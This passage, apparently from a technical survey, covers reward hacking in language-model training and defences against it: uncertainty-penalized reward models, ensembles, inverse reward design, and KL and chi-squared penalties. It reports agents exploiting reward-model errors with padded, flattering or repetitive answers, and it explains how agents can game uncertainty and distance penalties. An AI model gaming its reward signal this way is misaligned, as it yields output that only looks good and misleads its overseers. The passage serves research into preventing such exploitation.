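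Λ = gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance of the adapter weights. The cautious score is r − k√Λ or r − kΛ.

In one example of the kind of output that such a penalty should catch, a user asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. An agent trained for too long against a reward model replied with a long string of repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored the reply 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

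Yang and colleagues also combine their method with an ensemble by averaging the members' scores and treating their errors as independent. With five members that each have a variance of 1, this gives a combined standard deviation of 0.45, but the correct figure would be 1 if all five made the same errors. The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the scores are, so it can give a low uncertainty for an answer that the members score very differently.

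*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to infer a posterior from a few example judgments in its input, so it needs no separate calculation for each dataset. *RewardUQ* and the work above instead fit weights to a fixed set of choices.

### Heads, adapters and dropout

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian head with three methods that produce several scores for each answer and use their standard deviation as u.

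| Method | What varies | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Weights of the last layer, through a formula | One pass through the language model and one matrix product |
| 20 separate heads | Small networks that read the same features | One pass and 20 small heads |
| 8 adapters | Added weights throughout the network | Eight passes |
| Dropout with 20 masks | Which features reach the last layer | One pass, with the last layer repeated 20 times |

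The separate heads start from different random weights, and training penalizes each head for moving away from its starting point. The heads move towards the same scores where the data are informative, but elsewhere they keep their random differences, which show up as disagreement. All 20 heads use the same features, so, like the Bayesian head, they cannot account for information those features leave out.

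Adapters can change the features themselves, but they take more compute and all start from one language model. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network, and the amount of disagreement depends partly on how much the developer chooses to switch off. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to a language model trained directly on preference pairs, and scores an answer by how much more likely this training has made it. Because adapters and dropout take more compute, *RewardUQ* tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and tested the other two methods on models with up to 32 billion.

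### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies to a reward a designer writes by hand. Researchers had long treated demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence too, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

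They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the designer's true weights on a set of features, and let φ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Then

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ) / Z(w)

Here β measures how skilled the designer is, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents the inference from favouring weights that just give every behaviour a high score.

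The test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and lava with a target for a robot to reach. The designer never considers lava, and the training map has none, so no path through it crosses lava, whatever reward the robot follows. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot draws samples from the posterior and plans the path that does best under the worst sample. Some samples give lava a very low reward, so the robot drives around it. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

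A second test resembles the case of thoroughness and flattery. The robot's two sensors give matching readings on every terrain in training but differ on lava, which one reads as grass and the other as the target. The posterior includes rewards that depend on either sensor, so the cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors detect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested harder versions in which the robot gets 50 raw measurements instead of terrain labels. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted the reward to the raw measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

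Two practical details made a large difference. The first was taking the worst sample separately at each step, which worked better than taking it once for the whole path. The stepwise rule works if any sample gives lava a low score, while the whole-path rule needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. The second was the choice of zero point, which also matters for ensembles. Of the three tested, the average features from training worked best.

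Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this method would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold, which would be as unfamiliar as lava. They expect that using the posterior to decide when to ask the designer a question will be more useful than caution alone. Their model also requires the true reward to be close to one of the candidates and assumes that the designer makes no systematic mistakes. The second assumption is doubtful for human judgments, since many raters can share a bias.

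### When people disagree

More data would shrink the uncertainty described so far, but differences between people would remain, and they need another kind of model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study choices that depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model doesn't have, such as who is judging or which instructions they followed.

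Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The ranking reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, mildly annoys a high-income majority but matters greatly to a minority. If including it makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%, it adds 1.2 points on average. Yet only 20% prefer to see it, so an ordinary reward model gives a higher score to answers that leave it out. They also prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from preference comparisons alone, even with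 unlimited data.

Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives every answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of one point gives A 84% of the votes if the two variances add up to 1, and 69% if they add up to 4. A lead of half a point with a total variance of 1 would also give 69%. Comparisons with other answers help to tell these cases apart, because a contested answer loses some votes even to weak rivals. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a normal distribution cannot.

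Siththaranjan and colleagues state that this spread does not measure uncertainty from limited data. An answer unlike anything in the data may get a narrow spread, because the training method does nothing to widen it for such answers.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. To measure the effect of the hidden context, they computed the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture.

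They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32.1% without any caution, but for 13.4% when replies were judged by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

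Caution about disagreement helped here because the low end of the range reflected the harmlessness ratings, which should decide such cases. In the grant example, as with ensembles, the outcome would depend on which option is the reference answer, because a rule based on the low end picks whichever option counts as zero.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) estimate both kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Each of their models predicts a mean and a standard deviation for ratings such as helpfulness and coherence, and the standard deviation represents how much people differ in their ratings. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between the scores of three such models.

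The models were trained in two ways. Maximum likelihood rewards a model for predicting a spread that matches the ratings. The alternative draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating R. On average, that penalty is (μ − R)² + σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distribution. It is smallest when σ is zero, no matter how much people disagree. Yet the second method produced the more accurate reward model, scoring 92.9% on RewardBench against 91.7% for maximum likelihood. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, so success at ranking answers is weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are meaningful.

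### How closely the estimates track error

Subtracting uncertainty from a score makes sense only if the uncertain answers are the ones the model gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) formalizes this by assuming that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. Experiments are needed to test whether this assumption holds for real reward models.

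*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested uncertainty estimates from ensembles that compare summaries of Reddit posts. Every member started as a copy of the same language model with a new, random last layer, and training adjusted the whole network. To make the members differ more, each was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

Measuring the ensemble's error requires the true probability of each choice, which human labels don't provide. One reward model was therefore trained on all the human data, and its probabilities were treated as the truth. The ensemble was trained on labels drawn at random from those probabilities. Its predictions on new comparisons could then be checked against the true probabilities to see whether the error was larger where the ensemble's members disagreed more.

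The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the best result found. A correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variance. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, then for any two comparisons picked at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Their other experiment used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and neither did two other rules. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had found that a similar method often helped. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble's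 members were too alike because they all began as the same language model, but they did not test this by training several language models from scratch. They also studied only one task.

The same ensembles were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave a choice a 70% chance, people made that choice about 70% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because a calibrated model can still be wrong about individual comparisons. For example, if the true figure is 50% for half of the comparisons and 70% for the rest, a model that predicts 60% for all of them is perfectly calibrated. Yet each prediction is ten points too high or too low, and the predictions don't show which.

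Newer models and methods have not settled the question. *RewardUQ* trained four types of reward model on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. It counts a prediction as confident when the ranges r ± βu for the two answers do not overlap, where r is the predicted reward, u is its uncertainty, and β sets the width of the range. A good method should make confident predictions often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong. The paper's ranking score combines these two rates with accuracy.

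The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the separate heads on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the separate heads both did much better when they started from a language model already tuned as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Without that tuning, they did worse than adapters and dropout. Ranking scores also improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

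The overlap test also has a weakness, because it ignores uncertainty that two answers share. Answer D above has an uncertainty of 2.10. Another answer with the same flattery and half a unit less thoroughness would have almost as much uncertainty, so their ranges would overlap. But the uncertainty about flattery affects both answers equally and cancels out in a comparison. The uncertainty about the difference between them is only 0.11, while the estimated lead is 0.47. *RewardUQ* would count this as an unconfident prediction, although the model has good evidence about which answer is better.

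A more important limit is that *RewardUQ* deliberately did not optimize any agent against these scores, in order to judge the estimates separately from the many other things that affect a training run.

### Intervals with a guarantee

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents UARM, a method with a statistical guarantee. UARM learns from numerical ratings and predicts a set of quantiles for each answer, such as the rating that 10% of judgments would fall below. The training loss weights overestimates and underestimates according to the quantile being predicted. For the 90th percentile, it penalizes a prediction one point too low nine times as heavily as a prediction one point too high, so the best prediction is the value that only a tenth of ratings exceed.

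The quantiles divide the rating scale into intervals. UARM sets aside 20% of the training data and, for each answer in it, counts how many neighbouring intervals it takes to cover the real rating, starting from the narrowest block. It then picks the number that is enough to cover the real rating for 90% of these answers and uses it for every new answer. UARM uses the width of the resulting range as its measure of uncertainty.

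The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. If a new answer comes from the same source as the set-aside ones, it is equally likely to take any place among them when they are ranked by how hard they are to cover. So the chance that it is harder to cover than 90% of them is at most 10%, however good or bad the underlying model is.

Pan and colleagues evaluated UARM on the half of the test answers with the lowest reported uncertainty. They measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

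| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best rival on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, and the ordinary ensemble did only slightly better than a random half. However, the methods differ both in how well they predict ratings and in how well they identify their reliable predictions, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

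UARM is meant to stabilize reinforcement learning. In a common training method, the agent writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how far each score is above or below the group's average. In one example from the paper, a padded answer mistakenly gets a score of 20, which raises the average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 counts as below average. UARM multiplies each answer's influence by signal / (signal + noise), where the noise is larger for wider ranges. According to the abstract, this reduces exploitation of the reward model, but all the paper's results concern predictions of ratings in fixed test sets.

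The ranges also may not widen for an answer designed to exploit the model. Their width mostly reflects how much ratings vary among answers the model treats as similar. If the model mistakenly groups a padded answer with answers that raters consistently like, the range will be narrow.

### Why calibration can fail on selected outputs

Calibration describes an average over a set of outputs, and optimization changes that set. For example, a model of human judgment might give 95% ranges that contain the true score for 95% of an agent's ordinary answers. One answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the model greatly overrate it, and the range for such an answer always misses the true score. The ranges for the other answers contain the true score 96% of the time, so overall coverage is still about 95%.

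If best-of-100 sampling chooses the answer and flawed answers always score highest, a flawed answer will win in the 63% of sets that contain at least one. Even if selection didn't make the ranges less reliable for sound answers, they would contain the true score for only about 35% of the chosen answers. With best-of-500, the figure would be below 1%. The calibration test was accurate, but it included few answers like the ones the agent ends up giving.

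The guarantee for UARM fails for the same reason. It holds only if new answers come from the same source as the set-aside data, and answers picked for their high scores don't come from that source. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make their ranges unreliable, and they list continual recalibration as future work.

If the prior and the likelihood were both correct, the posterior would not have this problem. It would be right about each answer given everything the model had observed, including the answer with the highest score. Smith and Winkler advise shrinking estimates before choosing for this reason. Practical methods fall well short of a perfect posterior because they freeze the features, approximate the posterior around a single best fit, and set the prior's width by trial and error on ordinary data.

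Errors on unfamiliar material can also lean toward overestimates, which is the harmful direction. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied models that predict how likely a partly finished solution is to end in a correct answer. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the predictions were too high on average, and by more on problems unlike the training data.

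Subtracting the uncertainty gives the agent a second estimate to exploit, because it can raise r − βu with an answer whose estimated uncertainty is too low as well as with one whose score is too high. In the first section's example of 32 answers with equal spreads of quality and error, the chosen answer was about 1.46 points better than average. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate that varies by half a point for reasons unrelated to the real error would reduce that gain to about 1.38. The penalty helps only if it is larger for answers that the model overrates, and a test on ordinary answers contains few of those. Gleave and Irving also tested their ensembles on news articles, which the reward models had not trained on, but no agent had optimized its summaries against those ensembles.

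## Penalizing outputs unlike the human model's training data

The methods described so far lower an answer's score when the human model is uncertain about it. A related defence measures how far the agent's outputs are from the human model's training data and penalizes that distance. Some of its main ideas come from research on simulated robots, where agents exploited errors in learned simulators much as language models exploit errors in reward models.

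### From learned simulators to human models

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. One approach is to fit a simulator to the recordings, usually a neural network that predicts what follows each action, and train the agent inside it. The simulator is fairly accurate for behaviour like that in the recordings and unreliable elsewhere. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained agents this way without any safeguard on four simulated movement tasks. On three of them, performance outside the learned simulator could drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests the agents were exploiting the simulator's errors.

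Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty at every step:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, u is an estimate of the simulator's error and λ is the weight of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough to cover the reward the agent can lose through such an error, the agent's total reward in the penalized simulator is a lower bound on its real total. The trained agent's real total then falls short of any other behaviour's by at most 2λ times the u that the other behaviour accumulates. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best behaviour that stays where the simulator is accurate. In practice, nobody has a u that is never smaller than the true error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues use the largest spread that any simulator in an ensemble predicts, and they tune λ.

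The penalty can make a large difference. In one test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalized agent scored 2,531, more than the best recording (2,312). The method it builds on, which has no penalty, scored 14.

MOReL uses a hard limit instead. It trains four simulators, and if any two predictions of an action's result differ by more than a threshold, the episode moves to a halt state with a large negative reward from then on. Yu, Thomas and colleagues argue that a soft penalty is more flexible because the agent can take a few risky actions and return to familiar ground. But on 12 shared datasets, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The methods differ in other ways, so the hard limit may not be the reason. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for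 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends episodes in unfamiliar regions, but with zero reward from then on. That deters the agent only if continuing would earn more than zero, so the choice of zero point matters here as well.

Each part has a counterpart when the learned model predicts a person:

| Learned simulator | Reward model | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Prompt | Conversation so far |
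| Action | Complete answer | Agent's next reply |
| Predicted next situation and reward | Predicted score | Predicted response and rating |
| Subtracting λu | Lower score for an unfamiliar answer | Lower rating for an unfamiliar reply |
| Halting | Lowest possible score | Ending the conversation with a low rating |

Errors can build up when a model simulates a person, because an odd reply may draw an unrealistic response, which the simulator then has to continue from. A reward model scores an answer only once, so its errors don't build up this way. MOPO's theory assumes the reward is known, but it extends to a learned reward if one treats the reward as part of the predicted next situation.

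### Two different distances

The KL penalty in ordinary language-model training also measures a distance, but from the starting agent. The reliability of the score depends on the distance from the human model's training data.

Suppose a company trains a reward model on answers written by people and uses it to improve a chatbot with a different style. The reward model scores answers in the human style fairly reliably because they resemble its training data, but the KL penalty discourages them because the starting chatbot was unlikely to write them. A habit the chatbot already has incurs no KL penalty, even if it appears nowhere in the data and the reward model was not trained to score it. Distance from the starting agent matches distance from the reward model's training data when that data consists of the starting agent's own answers, but the two differ when developers reuse old preference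 data for a new agent.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that the KL penalty takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. As a result, they argue, its strength is hard to set, and a strong penalty stops the agent from exploring the full range of answers that the reward model could judge well.

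### KL and chi-squared

Even as a measure of distance from the starting agent, KL has a weakness with rare answers. Let π be the probability that the trained agent gives an answer, and π₀ the starting agent's probability. The KL divergence and the main alternative, the chi-squared divergence, are

KL = Σ π log(π/π₀)

χ² = Σ π(π/π₀) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The difference is small for modest changes and enormous when a very rare answer becomes fairly common. Suppose training raises one answer's probability to 1% and scales the others down equally:

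| Starting probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 |

The answer in each row is at least a hundred times rarer than the one before, yet KL only about doubles. A human model's errors are also most likely to have gone unnoticed on rare answers.

For best-of-n with continuous scores and no ties, an answer that outscores a share v of the starting agent's answers becomes nvⁿ⁻¹ times likelier. Averaging the square of that ratio over v and subtracting one gives

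χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1

For n = 32, chi-squared is about 15.3 and the KL bound is about 2.5. Their units differ, so only their growth can be compared. At n = 1,000, KL is only 5.9, while chi-squared is about 499. Doubling n adds about 0.7 to KL and roughly doubles chi-squared.

Chi-squared also has a direct connection to the judge's errors. If the judge is unbiased on the starting agent's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

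average error on the trained agent's answers ≤ √χ² × standard deviation of the error on the starting agent's answers

If the errors have a standard deviation of one point, best-of-32 can therefore overrate its chosen answers by at most 3.9 points on average, whatever pattern the errors follow. The average was 2.07 points when the errors were independent and normally distributed. KL divergence gives no bound of this kind.

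### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. An agent can then reach an arbitrarily high score while its KL divergence approaches zero and its real quality stays close to the starting agent's.

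Suppose, for example, that the judge's errors follow a power law, and the chance that it overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³ for any t of at least one. One answer in a million is then overrated by more than 100 points. An agent that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 1.5 points, with a KL of 0.08. If 0.1% of its answers are instead overrated by more than 1,000 points, the gain is the same but the KL falls to 0.013. The agent can make the KL as small as it likes by moving to larger and rarer errors. Its real quality barely changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

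Chi-squared instead rises from 100 to 1,000 in this example, so a chi-squared penalty would make the exploit unattractive. But this protection works only if the error has finite variance. With heavier tails, such as 1/t², the standard deviation in the bound is infinite, so the bound is useless.

Real reward models seem less dangerous than this. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then used an optimizer to search for high-scoring strings. An agent that output the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL of about 13, a very small gain for that much KL. However, their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Limiting the score to a fixed range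 would also rule out the extreme case, but may distort the goal when large real gains or losses matter, as in stock trading.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. If the errors are also independent of real quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise real quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose errors are not independent of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for average answers have normally distributed errors with mean zero and a variance of 4. The highest scores then go mostly to average answers with large positive errors, so stricter selection stops improving the result. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

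### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn chi-squared into a guarantee about real quality. They assume only that the score and real quality have a correlation of r on the starting agent's behaviour. Outside that behaviour, the two may differ by any amount. With gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

real gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

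This gives a rule for setting the penalty, which should be larger when the correlation is weaker. The guarantee requires a strong correlation. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-32 has a score gain of 2.07. The formula then guarantees a real gain of 0.41 at r = 0.9 and does not guarantee any gain below r = 0.85. If quality and score were jointly normal, the real gain at r = 0.9 would be 1.86. The guaranteed gain is much lower because it must hold for every pattern of errors compatible with the correlation.

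Their language-model experiment treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. The starting agent scored 16.37, and an agent trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. The experiment used the true scores to choose the strength of each penalty, which is impossible when those scores are unknown.

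A second finding, which matters more for agents that act over many steps, is that small changes to each decision can add up to a large change in outcome. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the training reward prioritized lowering the cost of insulin. An agent could give only slightly less insulin than the starting agent in each decision and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on decisions left the true reward at −73,400, no better than the starting agent's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the situations the agent reached and the actions it took there raised the true reward to −47,600. For a chatbot that gives one answer, penalizing decisions is equivalent to penalizing situations and actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to diverge in long conversations and tool use. They would also diverge in training with a simulated person.

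Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the score. Their objective is very similar:

r × score gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (score gain)²)

For best-of-32 at r = 0.9, it gives 0.42 instead of 0.41. Since the correlation is unknown, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for their language model. At that correlation, neither formula would guarantee any gain from best-of-32.

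### Pessimistic best-of-n

The chi-squared penalty can also replace the usual selection rule in best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the problem that n does two jobs. A larger n makes it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, but also that a badly overrated one is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a good agent is at most

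C/n + ε√n

where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting agent's answers and C is a coverage coefficient like the one Barla and colleagues use, with the starting agent in place of the data. The first term falls with n and the second rises. Even at the best n, the loss can be proportional to ε to the power of 2/3.

Their alternative gives each answer a probability of

π₀ × max(0, (score − c)/λ)

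where λ is the strength of the penalty and the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws n answers to estimate c, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one. With λ = 0.1, one extra point adds only 10 to the ratio π/π₀, instead of multiplying it by about 22,000 as under a KL penalty.

Suppose 90% of the starting agent's answers score 0.5, 9% score 0.8 and 1% score 1. With λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.432, and the share of top-scoring answers rises from 1% to 5.7%. A KL penalty with the same λ would raise it to 35%, and best-of-100 would pick a top-scoring answer 63% of the time. The pessimistic rule therefore avoids most of the damage if the top-scoring answers are exploits, but gives up most of the benefit if they are really the best.

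With a well-chosen λ, the loss is at most proportional to ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If C is small and ε = 0.001, the loss is on the order of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The bound does not increase with n. In tests on school-level maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic version stayed steady. The developer still has to choose λ, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

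### Measuring distance from the human model's data

All these chi-squared results assume somebody knows how accurate the judge is on the starting agent's answers. Two other methods use the reward model's training data instead.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, call their method AdvPO. It takes e, the list of features that enters the reward model's last layer, and computes

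u = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = aI + Σ eeᵀ

where a and b are constants and the sum runs over every answer in the preference data, chosen or rejected. This looks like the formula for the Bayesian linear head, but H in that formula contains differences between paired answers, while M contains the answers themselves. M therefore captures whether an answer resembles the data, even if the comparisons contain no evidence about how people judge it. In the earlier example, 100 comparisons paired equally flattering answers. Suppose each answer had one unit of flattery, and thoroughness was half a unit in one answer of each pair and minus half a unit in the other. AdvPO with a = b = 1 would then put the uncertainty about a unit of flattery at 0.07 points, although the Bayesian head correctly puts it at 1.

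AdvPO then looks for the worst case. The formula implies a region of plausible last-layer weights around the fitted weights θ. AdvPO finds the weights in that region that make the agent look worst compared with a set of reference answers, such as ones that people rated well. Writing g for the difference between the average features of the agent's answers and of the reference answers, the objective has an exact form:

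θᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − λ × KL

AdvPO scores every answer with the same set of weights, so opposite deviations cancel. If half the agent's answers have one unit more of an unfamiliar feature than the reference answers and half have one unit less, penalizing each answer separately would lower all their scores, but AdvPO's penalty would be zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is in general less pessimistic than penalizing answers one by one.

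Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 and human raters as judges. On summaries, AdvPO won 75% of its comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 18%. On dialogue, it won 31% and lost 20%, and the rest were ties. Much of the advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers, because AdvPO won only 55% and lost 39% when ordinary reinforcement learning used the same ones. The researchers also report that u rose during ordinary training as the reward model's score and the gold score moved apart, as a useful measure of distance should.

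Dai and colleagues use a stricter test of familiarity. Their reward model has a second output, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A token with zero predicted probability counts as unsupported. During training, the agent's estimate of future reward after an unsupported token drops to the lowest possible value, much as in MOReL's halt state, while supported tokens keep their ordinary values. In theory, the agent then converges on the best way of answering with only supported tokens. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so a practical version needs a small cut-off below which tokens count as unsupported.

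To check whether this test finds unreliable scores, they collected answers from a whole training run and compared the reward model's preferences with a gold model's. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

### Costs and blind spots

Those two figures also show a drawback of the method. An accuracy of 58% is better than guessing, so a strict rule discards some valid information the reward model has about unfamiliar answers. A correct answer could fail the test because it contains an unusual technical term. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in MOReL, which treats a situation as unknown whenever nobody can guarantee the simulator's accuracy, even if the simulator happens to be right.

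The agent's results therefore depend heavily on what the data contain. MOReL scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained four-legged robot and 1,001 with recordings of random movements. For a human model, the equivalent would be preference data with no really good answers.

Agents can also exploit the distance measure. A language model's KL divergence from its starting point can be computed from known probabilities, but measuring distance from a dataset, or between the situations two agents reach, usually requires another learned model. Liu and colleagues found that the network used to estimate the distance between agents' situations in Laidlaw and colleagues' method had too little training. It underestimated the distance for situations that the starting agent never reached, so agents kept visiting them. More training reduced the problem. In two environments, though, the network detected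 no such situations for any agent, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether there were none or the network had missed them.

The next-token test has a similar weakness. Each sentence added to an answer can be a plausible continuation of the last, even when the whole answer is longer than anything in the training data. The second output is then applied to a context unlike those it was trained on, just as the reward model is.

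Distance penalties don't correct the reward model's errors on answers that resemble its training data. In Dai and colleagues' test, the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on 24% of the supported pairs. Suppose 20% of the starting agent's answers flatter the user, flattery is just as common in the preference data, and the reward model overrates it. An agent that learns to flatter every time has a chi-squared divergence from the starting agent of only 4, compared with 100 for an agent that gives a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time. The flattering agent's distance from the human model's data may be close to zero, because each of its answers resembles thousands that people have already judged.

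## What happened when agents were optimized against cautious scores

Two studies from 2023 shaped the debate over pessimistic ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that optimizing against a pessimistic score from five reward models practically eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimization, but agents still exploited errors that all the members shared. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. Later experiments tried ensembles that needed less compute, other penalties and panels of LLM judges.

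### Five reward models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The starting agent, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better one. The researchers made a second version of the data with a random 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

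They trained five reward models on each version. In the main experiments, each model had 44 million parameters. All five started from the same pretrained language model, and the random seed changed only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4 by the usual formula. Neither the minimum nor the variance-penalized score showed any overoptimization, with either clean or noisy (partly flipped) labels. The mean score showed overoptimization only with noisy labels. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

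Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which kept the agent's gold score well below what it could otherwise have reached. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the gold scores under the ensembles stayed close to their peak.

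With an ensemble, developers also don't have to guess which reward model is safe. When Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with each of the five reward models alone, only some led to overoptimization. Performance on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones would, and the model with the worst validation loss was one of the safe ones.

### How much of the gain came from caution

Some of this benefit comes from averaging out errors, which doesn't require pessimism. Coste and colleagues counted how often the gold model scored an ensemble's final answer higher than a single reward model's. For best-of-12,500 on noisy labels, this happened 57.8% of the time with the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance rule. On this measure, using five reward models mattered much more than combining their scores cautiously.

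Caution made a larger difference in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), agents trained on the mean beat agents trained on a single reward model 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance rule. With the largest (1.3 billion parameters), the rates were 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance rule.

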